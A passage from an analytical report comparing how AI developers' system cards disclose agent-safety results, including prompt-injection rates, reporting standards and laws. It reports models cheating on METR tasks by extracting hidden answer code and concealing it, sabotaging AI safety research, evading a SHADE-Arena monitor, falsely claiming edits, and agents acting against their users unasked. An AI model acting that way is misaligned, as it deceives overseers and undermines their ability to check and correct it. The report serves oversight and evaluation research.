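The first row contradicts the AgentHarm series. According to the audit, Grok 4.20 is less willing than Grok 4.1 to help with misuse as an agent, but its AgentHarm rate is at least twice as high. The audit is better evidence of a change because it compares the two models within one card. The higher AgentHarm rate therefore does not prove that Grok 4.20 is more willing to do harm, although the second row suggests that it is when the system prompt pushes it toward harm.

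No such check exists for prompt injection, so the size of the decline there is unknown. Even by itself, the 33% is a serious warning, because developers can study a public benchmark's tasks and published attacks before they release a model. A good score would be weak reassurance for the same reason. The 33% would be a weaker warning if xAI had written new attacks for the April test.

The last two rows of the audit are the closest thing in xAI's cards to a measure of overeager behavior. xAI gives the agent extensive powers, has it learn of something seriously harmful, such as a plan to flood a village, and records whether it acts against the people it works for without being asked. This resembles the high-agency behavior that Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4. The fall from 22% to 14% is an improvement in such extreme cases, but it doesn't indicate whether an agent told to fix one file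 will also change others unasked.

Grok 4.20 also has a mode where several agents work on a task together. xAI published that mode's scores for chat refusals and sycophancy but left the AgentDojo and AgentHarm scores blank. Customers could therefore use the mode without any published rate for prompt injection.

### Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6

xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026), dated July 14, contains neither AgentDojo nor AgentHarm and gives no reason for dropping them. OpenAI and Anthropic retired several tests because recent models had nearly perfect scores. xAI's last published results, 33% and 30%, left a great deal of room for improvement. Grok 4.5 may have done much better, but in that case a final score would have been good publicity.

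The purpose of the cards changed at about the same time. The April card was meant to assess Grok 4.20's safety. The July card's stated primary purpose is to detail what Grok 4.5 can do, and most of it concerns coding, office work and research. It describes the model as able to carry out larger tasks on its own "while keeping its user in control", but none of the card's tests measures this directly.

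One of the new tests that touch on agent safety is FalseClaimBench, an internal xAI test. It compares an agent's account with the final state of the files to see whether the agent claims edits or fixes it never made. Grok 4.5 scored 84%, GPT-5.5 65%, Claude Opus 4.8 59% and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, 38%. Honest reporting matters after an accident because a user who hears about a deletion at once has a better chance of recovering the file. But an agent that deleted the wrong folder and admitted it could still get full marks.

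The GLM-5.2 score is a competitor's measurement, as is Anthropic's figure for prompt injections against Meta's Muse Spark. Such scores help customers compare products, but they can't replace the developer's own account. A competitor can test only what is on sale, and it usually can't tell whether a weakness is new, what caused it or which safeguards were switched on.

τ-bench, a banking test in the July card, checks whether an agent leaves a database in the correct final state. Grok 4.5 succeeded 32.6% of the time, the best result of the six models listed. The score does not separate harmless failures from harmful ones. An agent fails whether it never makes a requested transfer or sends the money to the wrong account. OpenAI's combined measure for GPT-5.6 has the same weakness, but OpenAI published the overwriting rate separately.

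xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), published on August 12 and revised five days later, drops FalseClaimBench and τ-bench after a single card. Readers therefore can't tell whether Grok 4.6 is as honest about its work as Grok 4.5. The nearest published evidence is a test of whether a model lies under pressure, on which the dishonesty rate rose from 0.67% to 1.90%.

The August card mentions staying within a task only as part of FrontierCode, a benchmark that tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept an agent's changes. One of its criteria is "scope discipline", which means changing only what the task requires. The others include correctness, style and not breaking existing features. Grok 4.6 scored 61.3% and Grok 4.5 scored 56.6%. With 150 tasks, a gap of that size could be due to chance, or it could come entirely from better style.

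Both cards report jailbreak tests, but these do not replace AgentDojo. In the July card, the attacks are in the user's message or the system message, not in outside material that the agent reads. HackerBench, another internal test, partly replaces AgentHarm. It measures how often a model complies with harmful or borderline hacking requests, but does not cover fraud or harassment. The compliance rate was 7.8% for Grok 4.5 and 6.9% for Grok 4.6.

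The August card is easier to use than its predecessors in one respect, because nearly every safety table shows Grok 4.5 beside Grok 4.6. It also raises Claude Opus 4.8's score on CyberGym, a test of hacking ability, from 0.0% to 78.1%. In July, xAI scored the model with its safeguards on, and it refused every task. In August, xAI compared models without their safeguards, using other developers' own figures where it could.

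The missing agent tests matter because agents running Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 work on files that users want to keep. Both models are the default in Grok Build, a command-line coding agent, and in add-ins for Word, Excel and PowerPoint. They are also available in Cursor, a code editor. None of xAI's five cards for its main models has a dedicated test of destructive actions.

| xAI card | Prompt injection | Destructive actions | Overeager behavior |
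|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, Aug 20, 2025 | Absolute score | Nothing | Nothing |
| Grok 4.1, Nov 17, 2025 | Absolute scores | Nothing | Nothing |
| Grok 4.20, Apr 7, 2026 | Absolute score | Nothing | Absolute scores in extreme scenarios, with earlier models |
| Grok 4.5, Jul 14, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Grok 4.6, Aug 17, 2026 | Nothing | Nothing | One criterion in a coding score |

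## How outside analysts have judged the cards

Some outside analysts check whether a system card contains particular information, while others check whether that information supports the developer's claims. Readers can easily see that xAI dropped its prompt injection test, because its earlier cards included one, but it is harder to notice when a developer draws too favorable a conclusion from a result it publishes.

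### Simula's analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

In June 2026, a team led by Michael Riegler at the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, analyzed Anthropic's new card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* compares the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how open and verifiable the documents are, but does not test the models. Customers could not have tested them then either, because Anthropic had shut both down worldwide to comply with a US export-control order.

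Simula found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results because the results depend on Anthropic's internal testing software, proprietary methods, very large amounts of computing power, or settings that the public versions lack. OpenAI and Google have similar problems.

The same difficulty affects many agent safety tests, but publishing the test items would let developers train on them. When an outside company runs a secret test, such as Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, readers have to trust that company instead of the developer.

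Simula credits Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination (test material leaking into a model's training data). But it criticizes Anthropic for no longer giving some details about contamination.

Simula's most serious criticism is that Anthropic reported three declines in safety quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Mythos 5 compromised AI safety research tasks about seven times as often as older models, resisted prompt injections less well and handled self-harm risks worse. The researchers call this way of reporting them the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed. They found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5 and concluded that the problem is industry-wide.

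### Whether the headline was too reassuring

Anthropic said that Mythos 5's level of misaligned behavior was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi and reviews most major cards as they appear, reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the rates behind the UK AI Security Institute's sevenfold increase were 14% for Mythos 5 and 2% for Mythos Preview.

The headline and the sevenfold increase compare Mythos 5 with different models, so they do not contradict each other. Thezvi reports that Anthropic's summary in the card placed Mythos 5 slightly below Mythos Preview on alignment. The announcement mentioned only Opus 4.8, which Mythos 5 had matched. Simula's criticism therefore applies more to the announcement than to the card.

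The 14% figure may also reflect milder behavior than Simula suggests. Simula interprets it as a model working against attempts to test it. But thezvi writes that Mythos 5 "continues" compromising the research and links this to a weakness for malicious continuations, in which a model carries on with a task that has already gone wrong. Continuing sabotage is a real failure, but a model that does so might never start any. Simula's summary also leaves out an improvement the institute found, which is that Mythos 5 refused to help with AI safety work in only 3% of cases, down from 13% for Mythos Preview.

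Simula's criticism on prompt injection is well supported for web browsing. Browser results from the cards before and after the June card show a large difference between the two Mythos models, whose resistance Anthropic had called broadly comparable. The May figures are from the Opus 4.8 card, as reported by VentureBeat, and the July figures are from the Opus 5 card.

| Model (share of browser attacks that succeed, safeguards off) | May 2026 card | July 2026 card |
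|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 31.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 5.9% | |
| Mythos 5 | | 29.7% |

Both cards describe 129 environments with ten attempts in each, and Opus 4.8 has the same score in both, so Anthropic probably used the same test. If so, attacks succeeded about five times as often against Mythos 5 as against Mythos Preview. The phrase "broadly comparable" was too generous for browser agents. In his review, thezvi also regretted the decline in browser safety, although he thought Mythos 5 matched the best earlier models on prompt injection overall.

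Analysts disagree about self-harm because they have different products in mind. In Anthropic's own app, thezvi reports, Fable 5 followed the company's self-harm policy 96% of the time, up from a previous high of 85%. The weaker results apparently came from long conversations through the API, the service for outside developers, which doesn't include the app's instructions. He also doubts that a higher score is better, because he thinks a good answer to a person in danger should sometimes break the policy.

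### Whether the evidence supports the claims

Anthropic tested agentic safety only on Mythos 5, although Fable 5 is the version it sells to the public. It wanted to separate the model's own behavior from the effect of Fable's safeguards. This makes comparisons between models cleaner, but thezvi calls the choice a mistake because customers need to know what happens with the safeguards on. Anthropic could have met both needs by running the tests with and without the safeguards, as it already did for many of its prompt injection tests.

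In his review of the GPT-5.6 card, thezvi disputed OpenAI's statement that severe misbehavior remained rare. He put the rate for one category, getting around restrictions, at about 0.25% of coding tasks, which he did not consider low. OpenAI's September figure of 0.135% for all severe flags can't be used to resolve the disagreement, because the method had changed.

He also objected to OpenAI relying on the model's written reasoning to identify misbehavior. He argued that training a model to pass such a test could teach it to hide its intentions or leave it unaware that it is overstepping.

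METR reached a more favorable view of OpenAI's safety practices from much the same evidence. In the review that thezvi quotes, METR describes trying to measure the length of software task that Sol could complete half the time. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The treatment of those attempts changed the result enormously:

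| How METR treats cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

METR thought it reassuring that OpenAI had found and shared evidence of cheating and concealment, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. thezvi was less reassured, arguing that Sol's attempts were clumsy and that a more capable model might hide its own successfully.

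The two agree on how to read the next card. METR warned that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It added that traditional pre-release testing cannot rule this out, since an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. By that reasoning, Astra's lower rate of severe flags is reassuring only if there is also evidence that the monitoring still works.

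Claude Opus 4.6 evaded the monitor 18% of the time when using extended thinking on SHADE-Arena, a test of hidden side tasks. VentureBeat treated this as a warning because the rate had risen from earlier models. Anthropic drew the opposite conclusion from the same figure, arguing in a separate risk report that a model with hidden goals would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught".

Who is right depends on how many successes a harmful plan needs. If it needs three in a row and each attempt is independent, the chance is 0.18³, or about 0.6%, which supports Anthropic. But if one hidden backdoor is enough, 18% is a serious risk. Anthropic did state that its safety conclusions would no longer hold for a model that scored above 60%, a condition that others can check.

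VentureBeat also questioned Anthropic's use of Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own evaluation, but replied that the risk was not significant because it had seen no evidence of dangerous goals in the model. This reasoning is partly circular, since Anthropic presumably used the same software for some of its checks for such goals.

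Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues (2026), at McMaster University and Université Côte d'Azur, used a more systematic method. They broke the GPT-5 card down into claims, the evidence for each and the reasoning that connects them. They identified 74 claims and traced them to 22 requirements that OpenAI had left implicit.

A developer might support the claim that a model resists prompt injection with a score of 0.998 against known attacks. The connecting assumption is that future attacks will resemble the known ones. A diagram of the argument lets readers see and challenge that assumption. It cannot show whether the developer ran the test properly, and analysts may disagree about what an unstated requirement is.

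All these analyses rely mainly on the developer's own text. Reviews by thezvi are further limited because he covers cards of up to 319 pages within days, skips much that has not changed, and gives weight to his general impression. He also used Anthropic's models to review Anthropic's Fable 5 card, with Opus 4.8 answering questions about the card and Fable 5 helping with his draft.

### Checklists and grades

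Other assessments give credit for disclosure itself. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scores the company's disclosures one item at a time. Anthropic earned a point for explaining how it acquires training data, based on a passage in the Claude 4 card about web crawling, paid contractors and users who had opted in. The point shows that Anthropic answered the question, but the answer may still be incomplete.

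In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published a table comparing what eight developers' cards covered. It looked for tests covering biological and chemical weapons, hacking, automated AI research, and scheming or misalignment. The table had no separate rows for prompt injection or destructive actions, so a developer could do well without publishing anything on either. It did record whether each developer ran its final tests on the version it released, which matters for any comparison. Z.ai got credit for doing so, although the table describes none of Z.ai's tests.

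The Future of Life Institute's main assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), grades companies on much more than their system cards. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators, including whistleblower policies, military contracts and plans for preventing catastrophe. They drew on public documents and a survey of the companies.

| Company | Overall grade and score | Risk assessment | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
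|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | D- | No |

The four companies that did not answer the survey also ranked lowest. They may have weaker safety practices, but not answering also lowers a company's grade, because participation is one of the indicators and the experts had less evidence about companies that did not take part. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral told AFP the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral makes open models, which users can download and modify.

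Like the cards, the index is hard to compare from one edition to the next, though the problem is smaller. It kept 35 indicators from the previous edition and added two, on safety incidents and military use. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C, but its score of 2.28 is only 0.02 below the boundary for a C+. The new indicators or slightly different judgments by the panel could account for the change. Readers can't check whether they did, because each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator and the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

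The index is of limited use for questions about agents. None of its 37 indicators is specifically about prompt injection or destructive actions. It also stopped taking evidence on June 3, 2026, before Anthropic published the Fable 5 card and OpenAI published the GPT-5.6 card. xAI's D- for risk assessment therefore came before the company stopped publishing AgentDojo and AgentHarm scores.

### VentureBeat's comparison tables

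VentureBeat has compared developers' cards several times for companies that buy AI products. After the release of Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat set it beside OpenAI's models on 16 points, ranging from the length of the card to the number of attacks that got through. The article warned that the companies' methods made direct comparison difficult, but the table encouraged it. One row claims to give the success rate of a single attack in coding:

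| Model | Figure in the row | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | Attacks on tool use in the Agent Red Teaming benchmark |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Outside firms' tests before OpenAI patched the model |
| o1 | 5% | Malicious code |

The 4.7% is the Agent Red Teaming score, as the same article later correctly reports, not a coding rate. The mistake also makes the article's arithmetic inconsistent. It reports that attacks on coding eventually succeeded in 70% of cases against Sonnet 4.5 and 63.0% against Opus 4.5, but calls this a roughly sevenfold improvement. Anthropic published a rate of 10.0% for Opus 4.5 in coding, which would make the improvement sevenfold.

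The same article contained a fair comparison. On the Agent Red Teaming benchmark, single attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5, 12.5% against Gemini 3 Pro and 21.9% against GPT-5.1.

VentureBeat's later tables focus on what each developer discloses, which is a sounder use of the cards. For Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama models, VentureBeat recorded which surfaces the developer tested, whether attackers had several tries and whether the developer acknowledged any decline. Anthropic tested four surfaces and acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.7 in coding. OpenAI tested one surface and did not describe the fall in its score as a decline. VentureBeat found no prompt injection rate from Google.

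Meta's figures instead measured the effect of its protective software, which cut the rate of successful attacks on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. This tenfold improvement shows how well the filters work, but it is little evidence of how safe a Llama model is when a customer runs it without them.

These tables do not show whether a developer's tests were good, since a company could fill every cell by testing four surfaces with weak attacks. VentureBeat partly addresses this by recording whether attacks adapted to the model and whether outsiders took part. It advises customers to treat any surface without a published rate as untested and to run their own attacks before deploying an agent.

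### The cost of publishing bad numbers

A developer that publishes more unfavorable results can look worse than one that publishes fewer. VentureBeat argued that Anthropic's 31.5% browser rate was a sign of fuller disclosure, but still reported in its headline that attackers had hijacked Anthropic's agent. A hurried buyer might compare that rate with OpenAI's connector score of 0.963, which implies a failure rate of 3.7%, and conclude that Anthropic's model was more than eight times as vulnerable. But in the Gray Swan test in Anthropic's July card, which covered both companies' models, attackers succeeded almost four times as often against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 4.8.

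Analysts who read the cards closely tend to credit developers for candor. Anthropic has the highest grade for information sharing in the AI Safety Index, METR praised OpenAI for sharing its incidents, and thezvi appreciated that OpenAI had drawn attention to Sol's misbehavior. But critics also use what developers disclose. Simula could cite the sevenfold increase only because Anthropic had published the UK institute's result in its card.

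The next card had no such result because the UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before its release, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Only selected US organizations could use the model, which can handle sensitive research in biology and cybersecurity. Any problems the institute found later would come too late for Anthropic to fix before launch. Readers couldn't tell from the 5.1 card whether the 14% rate had improved.

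Criticism can also change a product quickly. In the Fable 5 card, Anthropic disclosed a safeguard that would secretly make the model less effective at some work on building competing AI models. Anthropic expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Simula listed it among the card's governance problems, and users objected strongly. thezvi pointed out that many more people would now wonder whether a poor answer was deliberate.

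Users could object to the hidden safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it, and the company reversed the decision within 48 hours. It explained that attackers can probe a visible safeguard, so a hidden one can be narrower and block fewer harmless requests. But it called hiding the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologized. Flagged requests now go to an Opus model, and users can see when this happens. Anthropic also revised the card and listed the changes in it.

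### Replacing old tests

Developers defend changes to their tests by arguing that old ones stop being informative. When OpenAI replaced its tests of AI self-improvement in the GPT-5.6 card, it argued that newer models can attempt realistic projects from start to finish and that the new tests give a richer picture. Anthropic stopped reporting direct prompt injections because indirect ones are the more relevant threat to businesses. VentureBeat accepted that reasoning but noted that the change made year-to-year comparison harder. thezvi complained that many of the measurements in the GPT-5.6 card were incompatible with past cards, so he could not tell whether a given score was good.

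Anthropic stopped relying on many of its tests of AI research for safety decisions because recent models had beaten the best human results on them. The company still publishes the scores "for historical and trend comparison", according to the Fable 5 card, quoted by thezvi. This is a reasonable compromise, and either company could do the same with retired tests of agent safety.

thezvi's own proposal is for OpenAI and Anthropic to run their detailed tests on each other's models, and ideally on Google's too. There is a precedent. In 2025, Anthropic used a Claude-based auditor to hold thousands of simulated conversations with OpenAI models. It was not acutely concerned about sabotage or loss of control, but it had some concern about misuse and flattery in every model except o3. However, a rival designed this test and a rival's model did the probing.

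Independent testers would avoid that conflict of interest. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker, launched by late 2026, that compares how leading models behave as agents. Its results show large differences between the models, with open models doing worst. A tracker can't cover a developer's internal incidents or unreleased models, so it would complement the cards without replacing them.

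## What reporting standards and laws require

Three recent proposals for reporting AI tests, STREAM, Audit Cards and Evaluation Cards, would give readers much more information about each test. But none requires a developer to run the old model again or list what has changed since the last card, so a developer could follow all three and still publish two system cards whose agent safety scores can't be compared. California's law and the EU's code of practice concern severe or catastrophic risks, so they rarely apply to incidents such as a deleted folder or a hijacked inbox.

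### STREAM

STREAM is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out 28 criteria, written after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing on each criterion, and only information in the report itself counts. Google's newer model cards refer readers to older ones for some details, so they would get no credit for those details.

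Much of what STREAM requires matches the seven things that have to stay fixed before two scores are comparable:

| What has to stay fixed | What a developer reports under STREAM |
|---|---|
| Test items | The number of items and, for a partial test, how it chose them |
| Model version | The exact version tested and whether it is the one released |
| System prompt and tools | Prompting, tools, supporting software, and limits on time or length |
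| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get around them |
| Attempts | How it sampled the model's answers, and the number of runs |
| Grader | Who or what graded the answers, and whether anyone checked the grades |
| Unit of counting | How it calculated the score and, for agents, what counts as success |

Developers also report margins of error and any results under other conditions, such as different safeguards. If OpenAI's July 2026 card had included these items, readers would have known how many runs its scores for destructive actions were based on and whether GPT-5.5 still had its cautious prompt.

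Most of STREAM's criteria would apply to agent tests with little change. McCaslin and colleagues already include some details specific to agents, such as the number of subtasks and the agent's environment. The criteria on human experts fit less well, because a biologist's score is a poor baseline for how often an agent deletes the wrong file. STREAM lets developers use a different baseline if they explain it, and the previous model would be an obvious choice. An agent version would also need new items, including whether the attacker adapts to the model, how serious the damage was and how often the model suspected it was being tested.

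However, none of the 28 criteria requires a developer to retest an older model, though one of the sample answers mentions tests of two earlier models. Developers must disclose changes they make to a test that someone else designed, but not changes to their own tests since the last release. McCaslin and colleagues wanted to avoid adding much work beyond what a rigorous evaluation already takes, which may be why they did not require retesting.

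### Three reports checked against STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who also co-wrote STREAM, later applied it to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published in the spring of 2025. In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), they found that 16 of 23 criteria were met, at least in part, by one or more of the reports, and that no report met the other seven.

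Individual tests met fewer criteria than those totals suggest. One o3 test at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, while another met 8 of 22. No Gemini test met more than 5 of 19. The developers also omitted different information. On a virology test that all three used, Google gave margins of error but no human scores, and the other two did the reverse. Reed and colleagues concluded that developers could improve considerably by copying each other's best practices.

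All three reports omitted full details of prompting, tools and other settings. This gap would matter even more for agents, whose safety scores can depend heavily on the prompt, as Operator's did. None of the reports gave a sample question or stated what result would have changed its conclusions.

The virology test also shows how a comparison within one report can mislead. OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a version with one correct answer per question. The test's designers later recommended a harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer. o3 scored 44% on that version and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been saturated. OpenAI disclosed which version it used, but readers would also have needed to know that this version might not show an improvement.

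Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed, so their results probably make the industry's reporting in 2025 look better than it was. They also had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. Their study did not cover agent safety, where reporting may be better or worse.

### Audit Cards

An audit card describes the circumstances of an evaluation. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist that covers who did the testing, which version of the system they tested, what access and time they had, who paid them and who reviewed the work. A developer could publish the answers as a section of its system card.

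Two items on the checklist bear on comparisons over time. The evaluator states when follow-up tests will take place and what would make the results obsolete, such as further training or a change in the system's components. Such a notice would have been useful for GPT-5.5. OpenAI restated the model's avoidance score in July, and customers had no way to know when the first figure had stopped applying.

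Staufer and colleagues examined 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. None gave criteria for obsolescence, and only seven described the evaluators' access and resources. Only three covered how the evaluators were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and even these details tended to be about people who took the tests for comparison with the model, not the evaluators.

The audit card's checklist does not include the number of test items or runs, and relies on other guidance for such details. It also omits comparisons with older models, although Staufer and colleagues note that other experts want reports to explain how meaningful the differences from those models are.

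### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026) is both a proposed format and a working database of about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For each result, the database shows who reported it, which details are missing and whether other reports of the same model's score agree. Michael Riegler, one of the co-authors, led Simula's analysis of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card.

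About 96.5% of the results lack at least one basic setting that another team would need to repeat the test. For agent benchmarks, the database also tracks the evaluation plan and the limits on the run, and no result included either. In 180 cases where developers and outsiders had tested the same model on the same benchmark, the developers supplied none of the basic settings, while the outsiders supplied about 17%.

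The check for agreement could reveal some restated scores. It flags two reports of the same model's score when they differ by more than five percentage points, and it lists any known differences in settings. For example, one organization reported 61.8% for Llama 3.2 on a general knowledge test and another reported 20.9%.

But a five-point threshold is too coarse for safety tests on which models score near the maximum. For example, the 3.7-point rise in OpenAI's connector score for GPT-5.5 would fall below the threshold, even though it eliminated almost every failure. The threshold also doesn't depend on the number of runs, so a five-point gap counts the same after 20 runs as after 20,000.

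For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organization has reported a score. Nobody outside OpenAI can run its private test of destructive actions, so nobody else can check its scores.

| Does the proposal call for it? | STREAM | Audit Cards | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version of the model or test | Both | System version | Both, as far as the source gives them |
| Reruns of older models | No | No | No, it collects published results |
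| Sample size | Items and runs | No | Optional |
| Record of changes | Only changes to an outside designer's test | What would make the results obsolete | Optional note that a test is retired or replaced |

Readers could use the note in the last cell to see when a developer had dropped a test, but it was blank for every benchmark when Reuel and colleagues analyzed the database.

### What the laws cover

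In 2025, Staufer and colleagues reviewed 21 laws, voluntary norms and company policies. Most called for some assessment of AI models, but they differed on when it should happen, who should do it and how. Only two called for reports to state what access and resources the evaluators had.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signing it gives a company a recognized way to show compliance with the AI Act. Signatories send a model report to the AI Office before release. The report must cover severe risks, including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. An agent that evades human oversight could fall under loss of control, but one that deletes the wrong folder or obeys a malicious email normally would not, unless the developer treated the behavior as a sign of one of these larger risks.

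Under the code, developers describe how test scores compare across versions of the model, and when they update a report they add a dated log of what changed and why. But the log covers only one model's report, so a developer can adopt new tests for its next model without running them on the old one. Customers may not see the comparison, because the full report goes to the AI Office and the code requires a public summary only where one is needed to assess or reduce severe risks. Staufer and colleagues found that the third draft of the code, from March 2025, did not require the report to disclose evaluators' conflicts of interest.

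Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of frontier models to publish a report when they release a new model or substantially modify an existing one. They can do this in a system card. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident involving certain kinds of dangerous behavior. An agent that destroyed $5,000 worth of work for each of 300,000 customers would cause $1.5 billion in damage, but the losses would probably count as separate incidents.

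SB 53 does not require a developer to repeat its earlier tests or compare a new model with the last one. When a large developer makes a material change to its safety framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework is the company's policy on catastrophic risk, so this rule does not cover changes to prompt injection tests. The law therefore did not require xAI to explain why it stopped publishing AgentDojo scores with Grok 4.5.

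New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law, including its focus on catastrophic risk. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, but the shorter deadline does not make the scores in two system cards easier to compare.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for independent audits from 2028. Auditors can examine records that readers of a system card never see, such as the number of runs or the prompt behind an older score. Their access would help with comparing releases only if the audits covered everyday agent failures and the auditors had to check whether the tests had changed. Auditors who looked only at catastrophic risk could confirm that a developer had followed its own policy without examining its prompt injection scores.

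### For and against a fixed format

Fixed tests eventually stop being useful. If a rule had required OpenAI to keep its saturated connector test as its main measure, OpenAI would have reported reassuring numbers that carried little information. Similarly, the easier version of the virology test could not separate o1 from o3.

Another problem with publishing a test is that developers can train on it, deliberately or by accident. But a standard can require developers to describe a test without publishing all of it. Reed and colleagues argue that publishing one sample question is much less risky than publishing the whole set. Under STREAM, a developer can also withhold sensitive details if it shows them to an independent organization that vouches for them in the report. The attacks in an agent test could likewise be kept secret, with an outside tester confirming that they had not changed since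 the last release.

A more serious objection is that a complete report can describe a weak evaluation. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the evaluation is badly flawed, and they warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks for review to a report that says it had no review and justifies this. Reuel and colleagues assign no grades because they worry that developers will present a high completeness score as proof of a good evaluation.

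This is a good reason not to treat a completed form as a safety certificate, but filling it in is still useful. If a developer reports that it ran 20 easy attacks once each, readers can see that the test was weak, which they couldn't tell from "99% resisted" alone.

Forms also take time to fill in, and evaluators often work under tight deadlines. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that detailed reporting could especially burden small organizations. According to Reuel and colleagues, developers have not widely adopted documentation they must complete by hand, so the database collects most of its information automatically, but it can collect only what somebody has already published.

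A standard could avoid much of the problem with fixed tests by regulating how developers replace them. A developer that tested model A on an old set of attacks and wants to use a harder set for model B would run both models once on both sets and publish all four scores. It already has A's score on the old set and needs B's on the new one, so the rule adds two runs. If A resisted 97% of the old attacks and B 99%, but A resisted 70% of the new ones and B 91%, readers would see that B had improved and that the old attacks were too easy to show most of the difference. The developer could then drop the old set.

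Under this rule, a developer could still choose a new test that happens to favor its new model, or train that model on attacks similar to those in the test. The developer would also have to keep the older model available in the form it first tested, with the same prompt and settings. This should usually be possible for a model released a few months earlier.
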